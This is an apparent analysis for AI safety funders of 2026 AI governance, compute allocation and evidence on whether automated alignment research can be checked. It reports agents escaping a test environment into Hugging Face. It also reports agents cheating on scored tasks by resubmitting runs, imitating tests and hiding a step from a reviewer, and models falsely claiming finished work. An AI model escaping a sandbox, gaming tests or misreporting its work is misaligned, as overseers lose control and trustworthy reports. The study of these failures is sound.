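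Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, rejects the first condition. In a passage quoted by Transformer, he writes that developers can fail many times and recover, because new models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far improved smoothly. Dalrymple has lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent, but only with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. These are personal judgements, but the difference matters a good deal to a funder, because Dalrymple thinks much of the risk has already gone, while Greenblatt thinks reducing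 it depends on the kind of effort that governance money is meant to bring about.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between halting AI development and continuing at the current pace. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about alignment. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

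In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because its benefits are so great, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. Delay also matters to him personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. This is a serious gap, because Anthropic's promise to stop offers little protection if the company can't recognise the danger.

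### What companies and governments did in 2026

Companies have shown that they can pause briefly without a law requiring it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks while it secured its research environments. Its agents had earlier left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said this came at a "real competitive cost", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

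Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the delay was meant to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model, and was not caused by any incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety, security and related teams, with more than 100 other employees following them, and that smaller-scale research has continued.

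Sceptics have good reason to ask what the delay proves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. But it accepts that the company did move something, because Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Funders might conclude that outsiders have more reason to trust a company's account of its own restraint when the company would be punished for lying. Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, the six-week delay is 6 to 12 per cent of the year or two Amodei hopes for.

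Restraining a whole industry is harder because commercial rivals rarely hold back, though scientific rivals may. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep genetic research from outrunning knowledge of its risks, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the slowdown wasn't going to happen.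 The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan a Cold War tactic for holding China back. According to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*, Trump adviser David Sacks said that companies that really wanted to slow down should do it without asking permission.

Anthropic nevertheless committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Amodei writes that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar measures across the industry. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. So the administration endorsed some outside scrutiny of AI even though it wouldn't slow AI down.

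These events are encouraging for people who want transparency and short delays, but discouraging for those who want a halt. Even the executives who asked for a slowdown ruled out a halt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that pacing doesn't mean stopping. UA.News reports that Amodei considers voluntary steps insufficient because only a law can ensure that every company complies.

### What an inspector would have to judge

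Governance restrains developers instead of evaluating their research, but its rules still need inspectors, and many proposed rules require the inspector to evaluate a safety claim. Governance may therefore offer only limited protection if AI work can't be checked.

Amodei's outline for American legislation includes several such rules. As UA.News describes it, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. thezvi supports most of this but asks who would decide whether a risk report was good enough, and doubts that anyone could write reporting requirements that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53,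 a Californian law, and kept a separate policy of its own.

Amodei admits that, although Anthropic's published reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposes embedded evaluators, who could watch how a company trains its models and report what it leaves out, although thezvi says that companies have so far given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. With full access, an evaluator could establish that a company had followed its own procedures. But it is a fuzzy question whether those procedures are enough to make a more capable system safe, and the evaluator may be no better at answering it than the company's own staff.

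When nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the effect of a licensing law depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator has to show that a model is dangerous before blocking it, nearly every model gets through with official approval. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, nearly every model is blocked, and the law in effect halts development. Legislators may not realise that they are choosing between these outcomes, and companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for the first.

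OpenAI has suggested using a measurement to decide when the question arises. It wants limits on how far AI can exceed people in intelligence, which could rise over time, and it wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. As NDTV Profit reports, it thinks thresholds could rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p),

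where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower figure. Anyone with access to the model and an agreed text can calculate this. But OpenAI's main criterion for passing the first threshold is whether people can still monitor the model, and somebody has to judge that.

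Anthropic says it won't use a new frontier model for research into more capable models until 14 days after training it, and Tech Trenches reports that the company wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer. An inspector can count the days, but Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, so the inspector must also tell safety research from capability research. Anthropic currently draws that line itself.

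Limits on computing power require the least from inspectors, who would not need to understand what a model is thinking. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research which finds that computing power can be detected and counted, that monitoring chips could verify rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But such limits are crude. They hold back useful and dangerous systems alike, and they would need tightening as developers learned to do more with the same chips.

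### Where the computing power should come from

A regulator could also help safety research by giving it more chips, with or without slowing development. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether those chips should come from serving customers or from capability research.

The model follows one AI company from the point at which AI can automate coding to the point at which it outperforms top human experts. At first, capability research gets 50 per cent of the company's computing power, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. If nothing changes, the journey takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI. Gan takes these two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which has made its own proposals for slowing AI, and stresses that the resulting numbers show what such judgements imply and aren't estimates. At any moment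 the danger is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

F is the current level of capability, h(F) is the risk from each month spent at that level, and k(F) is the risk from each further step in capability, however quickly the company takes it. S is the stock of safety knowledge. If H is the total hazard over the period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

More safety knowledge reduces every later risk by the same proportion. At the starting rate of safety research, the company learns enough to halve these risks about every eight months. Half of this learning needs no dedicated chips, and the other half has diminishing returns to extra computing power, so raising safety research's share of computing power from 5 to 14.8 per cent speeds up learning by only about 36 per cent.

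Taking the chips from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking them from capability research slows progress. Safety researchers then have longer to learn before each dangerous level, but the company also spends longer at each level, and customers wait longer for better models. Because the company's stock of chips keeps doubling every six months, halving the share for capability research delays the last level only from month 18 to month 22.

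When safety research already has 14.8 per cent of all chips, a further unit taken from capability research removes 25 per cent more hazard than one taken from customers. Which source removes more hazard per unit of lost service depends on what happens to the chips that capability research no longer needs at the end. If all of them can serve customers, finishing late loses a lot of service, and the hazard removed per unit of lost service is 0.062 when the chips come from capability research and 0.084 when they come from customers. If none of them can, the figure for capability research rises to 0.111, higher than the figure for customers. The two sources are equal when customers can use 63.5 per cent of all chips at the end.

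Gan adds that, according to its 2026 accounts, one leading company spent at least 73 per cent of its computing budget on work other than serving paying customers. Because research takes such a large share, slowing it would sacrifice less than cutting customers' use, even if customers could use all the computing power it freed. Deeper cuts to customers' use also strengthen the case for slowing research, because each further cut hurts customers more.

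Gan finds that the company can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe without slowing capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent if customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service and the company concentrates the extra safety research early, when it can protect against more of the later risk. With a more optimistic starting estimate, the chance falls from 25 to 14 per cent. None of the rules Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by more than one further percentage point for the same loss of service.

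Funders shouldn't read this as proof that safety research works, because Gan set the research's productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, as one reading of the AI Futures Project's example suggests. The model also assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its chips and enforce the allocation, that rivals matter only because they set a deadline, and that the danger ends with the journey. But Gan finds that continuing danger hardly changes who should pay.

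The model also assumes that safety research adds to knowledge, with no one judging whether it is sound. If people can't tell sound research from convincing imitations, a reasonable way to represent this is to make safety research less productive. Gan shows that below about 16 per cent of the assumed productivity, slowing capability research increases the total hazard, because the extra months of exposure outweigh the little that anyone learns. This is an objection to the claim that restraint is worthwhile whether or not AI work can be checked. If it can't be checked, a modest slowdown might do nothing or make matters worse.

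Gan's model requires the company to finish, with no milestone more than 12 months late. It therefore can't represent a world that stops before the dangerous levels and stays there, so it isn't an objection to a halt.

### Three kinds of governance spending

Policy researchers work out what rules should require, who should inspect and what should happen when evidence is missing. Advocates try to get governments and companies to adopt the rules. Technical enforcement tools, such as ways to monitor chips, let the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. The ratings have the same basis as those for the other lines of work.

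| Spending | Wide scenario | Partial scenario | Failure scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research | Medium: audits and licences can work, because people can judge the claims behind them | High: rules need to rest on what inspectors can measure, and somebody has to work out how | Low: most audits would mislead, and a halt needs political support more than new designs |
| Advocacy | Medium: companies in a race may skip checks that they could do | High: extra months are useful, and companies have already accepted short delays | Medium: a lasting halt would protect people, but it is the hardest thing to win |
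| Technical tools for enforcement | Medium: rival companies and states still need proof that others are complying | Medium: tools can verify amounts and dates, but not which research counts as safety | Medium: inspectors can count chips without judging AI work, if governments agree to let them |

Enforcement tools get the same rating throughout the table because their value depends much more on politics than on whether people can check AI work. Of the options listed, they are therefore the closest to insurance against getting that question wrong. There is also some demand for them. Inc. Russia reports that 1,178 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on mechanisms that could slow AI development if necessary.

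Tools for enforcing a halt are of little use if nobody agrees to one. Suppose the chance of an agreement to halt is 5 per cent and the chance of being able to enforce it is 50 per cent. Raising the chance of agreement to 8 per cent would then do as much good as raising the chance of enforcement to 80 per cent. This favours funding advocacy if the first increase would cost less than the second, but nobody knows whether it would. The comparison also ignores that governments will probably be more willing to sign an agreement they can verify.

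The medium rating for advocacy in the failure scenario is the most debatable. Someone who believes that public opinion can change quickly, and who saw how far company leaders moved during 2026, could reasonably rate it high, while someone who thinks neither Washington nor Beijing will stop first should rate it low. The terms of an advocacy grant should specify whether the goal is a delay or a halt, because a campaign that delays development by six months could be a success in the partial scenario but nearly worthless in the failure scenario.

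## How likely each scenario is on present evidence

Nobody can directly observe which of the three scenarios is true, so a funder has to estimate how likely each experimental result would have been in each scenario, and shift probability towards the scenarios where it was more likely. A result that was about equally likely in all three should not change the funder's probabilities, however remarkable it is. Several of the most remarkable results from 2026 were nearly as likely in one scenario as in another, so they should change those probabilities very little.

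### Ten failures that a test can score

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published the strongest evidence so far that AI agents can do useful alignment work. They picked ten kinds of model failure that public tests already measure, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents saw the score before they tried again.

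The researchers scored each test like performance gap recovered, with the untrained model as the baseline and a perfect score as the ceiling. Each failure had three to five tests, and they combined the scores with a geometric mean (multiply the shares, then take the root), so agents couldn't do well by concentrating on one test. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, where an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. The researchers also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

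The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking, and was 82 per cent for deception. On a test that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The improvements also persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all of the conversations in which an AI auditor tried to draw out the bad behaviour. When agents optimised against a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

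For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

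This reflects less badly on the humans than it seems to, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of about two points, the top scorer would appear around five points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, which mostly shows how rarely an untested first idea works.

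In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap on the audits, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on these audits, and the two models are only two points apart on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. People supervising superhuman systems would face a much larger difference in capability.

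The researchers checked all 1,601 runs for cheating and excluded 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated the test, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. None of the excluded runs would have produced the winning method. Another copy of Opus 4.8 confirmed each case, so the 2.4 per cent covers only cheating that one AI system recognised in another. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

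The researchers chose these tasks partly because a test shows whether a method works, so no fallible person has to judge it. That makes the results more trustworthy, but it also means they provide almost no evidence about what people can judge.

### A high score without a solution

Earlier in 2026, Wen and colleagues set nine agents to work on weak-to-strong training and scored them by performance gap recovered, the fraction of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong ceiling that a method closes. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in total.

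The methods did less well elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another worked only on mathematics. The researchers then applied a method that had scored 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and got an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they used the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. A funder should still give this result some weight, because this test was the closest the experiment came to real use.

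The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one. On the programming task, they grouped solutions by the AI model that had written them and worked out which groups were usually correct. Neither trick taught anyone about weak supervision, so Wen and colleagues let the agents optimise only on the chat task, which was harder to cheat. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours.

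Even this measurable task involved some judgement, because a person had to notice that these tricks weren't solutions, and the researchers apparently did this well. They were worse at predicting what would work, and learned from the score that agents had succeeded with many ideas they had expected to fail. In the partial scenario, people would often be similarly poor at judging an idea on its merits but able to recognise a success when there is something to measure.

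### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Most open-ended research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore took the central questions of two unpublished, human-written NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for NeurIPS.

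The reviewers gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, from repairing rented machines to running hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 project collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. The agents' starting hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors. But they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. One agent tested a few signals inside a model, found nothing useful and concluded that there was nothing to find, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

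Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw nearly all the same problems. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the question in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. The team plans to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the result may soon be out of date.

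The experiment offers only limited support for the verification premise. Both experts confidently recognised bad work, but they had spent months on the same question, so the experiment doesn't show that checking the work took less effort than doing it. The two papers were also plainly bad, whereas the dispute is about work that looks good. People could have rejected these papers in any of the three scenarios.

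In the experiment, the agents' own AI reviewing tool never recommended acceptance through fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the complaints that the experts later made, such as hand-picked data, but listed them alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

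Kirgis and colleagues see signs here that AI is better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could train agents on the reviewers' verdicts. But they point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Including a few strong papers would have tested whether AI reviewers can tell them from weak ones.

### Slow progress on fuzzy tasks, and false claims of success

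Leike's *Alignment is not solved* describes both measurable and fuzzy work at Anthropic in 2025. In automated audits, the Claude models released in September and November misbehaved much less than those released in May. Misbehaviour by models acting as agents fell to almost nothing after researchers added some training material aimed at it. But his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks.

We would expect that contrast under the partial scenario, but it is weak evidence. Leike gives no figures for the fuzzy tasks. If he is right that the team's labelled tasks didn't benefit from reasoning, the problem may be the choice of tasks rather than human judgement. Also, that one team had difficulty building good tools in one year doesn't show that nobody can build them. On the other hand, Leike is an optimist describing his own team's work, so he had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.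 Bowkis and colleagues also say that progress has been minimal, but they cite Leike for this, so a funder shouldn't count it as a separate report.

Bowkis and colleagues take two other figures from the developers' documents. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Impossible tasks make this easy to measure because every claim of success is false, so nobody has to inspect the work.

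These rates describe different behaviours in different models, so they can't show which company's model is more honest. They also don't apply to research in general. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of runs on tasks where real improvement was possible. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

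The higher figures matter most when nobody knows that a task is impossible. If there is no reliable way to rule out scheming in a model, an agent asked to find one may claim to have found it. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are relatively easy to catch. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much bad work judges will receive than of whether judges can recognise it. They should lower a funder's estimate of automated research's value more than they change the probabilities of the scenarios.

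### People judging debates

In the best recent experiment with human judges, by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after people read a debate. The researchers recruited 507 people online for five versions of the experiment. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated topics such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

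The rise looks larger than it is because these judges started below 50 per cent, so tossing a coin would also have improved their score. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right at the end, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. The people who heard a single adviser went from 51 per cent to 49, finishing nine points below the debate group, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues add the judges who read a debate before discussing it with others. Of this larger group, 61 per cent were right after the debate, which is much harder to explain by luck.

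Judges were also right more often when they were confident. Those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, though only 28 per cent of judgements were that confident. Somebody who relies on human judges could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for further study. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which went from 63 to 62 per cent.

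The comparison with a single adviser makes debate look better than it should, because the experimenters assigned the adviser each answer in turn, so it argued for the wrong one half of the time. An ordinary AI assistant argues for its own answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which extra assistance gave people no overall advantage over consulting a capable model of this kind. It reports no known published test in which any oversight method had beaten that approach with human judges and a modern frontier model. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated the factual accuracy of sentences. Showing them search results and evidence raised the accuracy of their ratings to 73 per cent, significantly more than debate did, and most other kinds of help made no significant difference.

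A supporter of debate can fairly reply that it is meant for advisers who may be wrong or dishonest. An honest and accurate adviser is hard to improve on, but people can't assume they have one. But none of these experiments tests the judgements that divide the wide scenario from the partial one. Carro and colleagues used simple factual claims that required no long chain of reasoning. They wrote the claims themselves and didn't have experts check them. Someone who can be talked out of a false belief about aircraft may still be unable to tell whether a safety case is sound.

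### Changing the probabilities

A funder can turn these assessments into numbers with Bayes' rule. Let P(S) be the probability of scenario S before seeing the evidence E, and P(E | S) the chance of that evidence if S is true. Then

P(S | E) = P(S) × P(E | S) / [sum of P(S) × P(E | S) over the three scenarios].

Suppose the funder starts with probabilities of 0.3 for the wide scenario, 0.4 for partial and 0.3 for failure, and thinks the success with the ten measurable failures was twice as likely under either of the first two as under the third. Doubling the first two probabilities gives 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, which add up to 1.7. Dividing each by 1.7 gives about 0.35, 0.47 and 0.18.

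The starting probabilities and the factor of two are assumptions, and two may be too high, because even in the failure scenario people could have a good test for sycophancy and agents could do well on it. With a factor of 1.2, the updated probabilities would be 0.32, 0.42 and 0.26. The best argument for a larger factor is that the methods also worked on tests and models that the agents had never seen.

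Successes on measurable tasks are equally likely under the wide and partial scenarios, so the ratio between the two stays at three to four, whatever the factor. A hundred more such successes would push the probability of the failure scenario towards zero, but they couldn't raise the probability of the wide scenario above 0.43.

The funder also should not double the numbers again for the work by Wen and colleagues. The two experiments come from the same company, share two authors and use similar agents, so many of the things that could have made one succeed would also have helped the other. Treating them as independent would give 0.39, 0.52 and 0.10 (rounded), but the right figures are probably closer to those after one success.

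Leike's report is relevant to choosing between the wide and partial scenarios. Suppose that little progress on fuzzy tasks was 0.8 times as likely in the wide scenario as in the other two. In the table, the adjustment for this comes after the one for the success on measurable failures.

| Evidence added | Assumed likelihood | Wide | Partial | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
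| Success on ten measurable failures | Twice as high in wide and partial as in failure | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Little progress on hard fuzzy tasks | 0.8 times as high in wide as in the others | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

Someone who trusts the report more, and thinks it was only half as likely in the wide scenario, would end with probabilities of 0.21, 0.57 and 0.21. The rejected papers, the false claims of completion and the debate experiment shouldn't change these numbers much, because each was about equally likely in every scenario.

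Evidence this weak won't bring the two sides to agreement. A pessimist who starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 would still give the failure scenario 0.67 after the success on measurable failures. People can therefore still disagree about spending after reading the same papers and updating correctly.

### What would separate the wide and partial scenarios

A useful finding would have to involve judgement, on questions to which somebody knows the answer or will soon learn it. Nobody has yet run most of the tests that could produce one, but several possible results would be informative:

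- People with good AI assistance find flaws in threat models or safety arguments about as often as they find bugs in code. In the partial scenario, a large difference should remain however good the tools are.
- Reviewers who haven't worked on a question can tell strong AI-written papers from weak ones, and later experiments support their verdicts.
- Models trained only on measurable tasks also do well on fuzzy tasks whose answers the researchers have kept back.

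One clear result of this kind could outweigh everything in the table. If it were three times as likely in the wide scenario as in the other two, it would raise the wide scenario's probability from 0.30 to 0.57 and lower the others from 0.51 to 0.31 and from 0.19 to 0.12. If good attempts to produce such results kept failing, the wide scenario would become less likely.

Telling the partial scenario apart from the failure scenario requires different evidence. The most worrying sign would be if improvements measured in tests repeatedly disappeared outside them, as one did when Wen and colleagues tried it on a production model. Another worrying sign would be if outsiders found cheating that the researchers' own checks had missed.

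A funder should also ask how each result changes as AI systems improve, because current judges aren't much weaker than the systems they assess. When Kenton and colleagues used a weaker AI judge, the model they were training learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. In the 2025 study that Elasky and colleagues cite, debate did best of four oversight games at a given difference in ability, but it too did worse against stronger systems. A funder would learn more from repeating the same test as the gap in ability between judge and model widens than from one very accurate measurement at today's gap.

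## What is already funded, and where extra money counts

Funders of alignment research add to what others already spend, so they can't set their budgets from only the value of each line of work and the probability of each scenario, as a sole funder could. A very valuable line of work can still be a poor use of the next million pounds if a company was going to pay for it anyway or there is nobody left to hire.

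A less valuable project can be the better one to fund if nobody else is likely to do it. In an example with invented figures, one project would be worth 10 units of safety, but there is an 80 per cent chance that a company would do the same work this year anyway. Another would be worth only 4 units, with a 10 per cent chance that somebody else would do it. Funding the first adds 2 units on average, and funding the second adds 3.6. The estimate of 2 units is too low if the company would spend the money it saved on other safety research, and too high if it would spend it on making models more capable.

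### Who pays, and for what

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million when it announced its first 60 grants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates that announcement to 20 February 2026. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals.

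The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and their projects depend to different degrees on the premise that AI work can be checked. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, so the project depends on the checker being good enough. Two researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works, developers could predict more about a model before anyone judges its output.

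UK AISI had promised another round of its alignment fund for the summer of 2026. It now writes on the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

OpenAI supplied $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the money. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It wants outsiders to do conceptual and "uncorrelated" work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. OpenAI is therefore funding a small hedge against its own approach.

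Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, nearly ten times the Alignment Project's total.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports mostly academic research. Its 2026 call offered grants in two tiers, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million or more, and the foundation said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier. One of the call's three aims is to oversee AI systems with superhuman capabilities.

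The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give money in the field, reports that the fund gave $35 million across 89 grants in 2025. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave smaller sums to individuals and new projects. Its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back and closing it. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the fund's successor, which starts with about $1 million and will mostly make grants below $150,000.

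| Funder | Money | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million, with the first 60 grants announced in February 2026 | Theory and experiments from many disciplines |
| OpenAI, through the Alignment Project | £5.6 million of that total | Independent conceptual and theoretical work |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and field-building |
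| Schmidt Sciences | Individual grants of up to $5 million or more; the 2026 call closed in May | Explaining misalignment, measuring it, and overseeing superhuman systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million in 2025, $20–40 million planned for 2026 | Restrictions on AI, and examples of its positive use |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Just under $35 million from 2017 until it closed | Small, early and speculative projects |

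Research on containing untrusted models needs its own line in a funder's budget. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* separates preventing harmful actions by systems that may attempt them from designing systems that don't attempt them.

### What the funders assume about checking

Schmidt Sciences asks most explicitly for oversight methods for settings where people can't directly evaluate whether an AI system's work is correct or safe. That assumes unaided judgement will fail on some important work, which is true in all three scenarios. The foundation is betting that tools can at least partly compensate. It also warns applicants not to propose a new benchmark without a credible argument that it measures the right thing and will keep doing so when developers optimise against it. This warning is sensible if people can check only what they can measure, because a bad measure would then mislead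 everyone who relied on it.

OpenAI made its grant so that outsiders would prepare for the possibility that current methods fail, which implies less confidence in checking AI work than its reasons for its internal research do. The Alignment Project takes a similar view of current methods. The institute that runs it employs Bowkis and colleagues, who doubt that people can judge safety assessments written by AI.

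Most of Tallinn's priorities depend less on anyone's ability to evaluate AI research, although some, such as safety specifications, need more judgement.

The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. This is a common way to fund new organisations, whose successes eventually become obvious. It is riskier for conceptual research if AI work cannot be checked, because the fund might then mistake a persuasive but failed project for a success and fund more like it.

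### Money, people and judges

The bulletin's figures for expected giving in 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient. The total counts some money twice, and many of the figures are the compiler's guesses. For example, the compiler puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400 million, well above Coefficient's own figure. The total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Next Web reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, but its work on "AI resilience" includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety.

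When one organisation supplies this much of the money, its mistakes can spread to the whole field. If Coefficient's staff overlooked an important problem, researchers would have a financial reason to overlook it too. This gives smaller funders a reason to make their own judgements instead of copying Coefficient's, because although they can still be wrong, they are less likely to be wrong about the same things.

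Coefficient doesn't describe money as its main constraint. Its staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that important gaps remain for which they have received no good applications. Working out what is missing and recruiting people to do it takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among applications, and they closed an open call for proposals to free up that time. The bulletin lists 70 people working on AI safety at Coefficient and only two at the OpenAI Foundation, who would each have to give out about $125 million this year.

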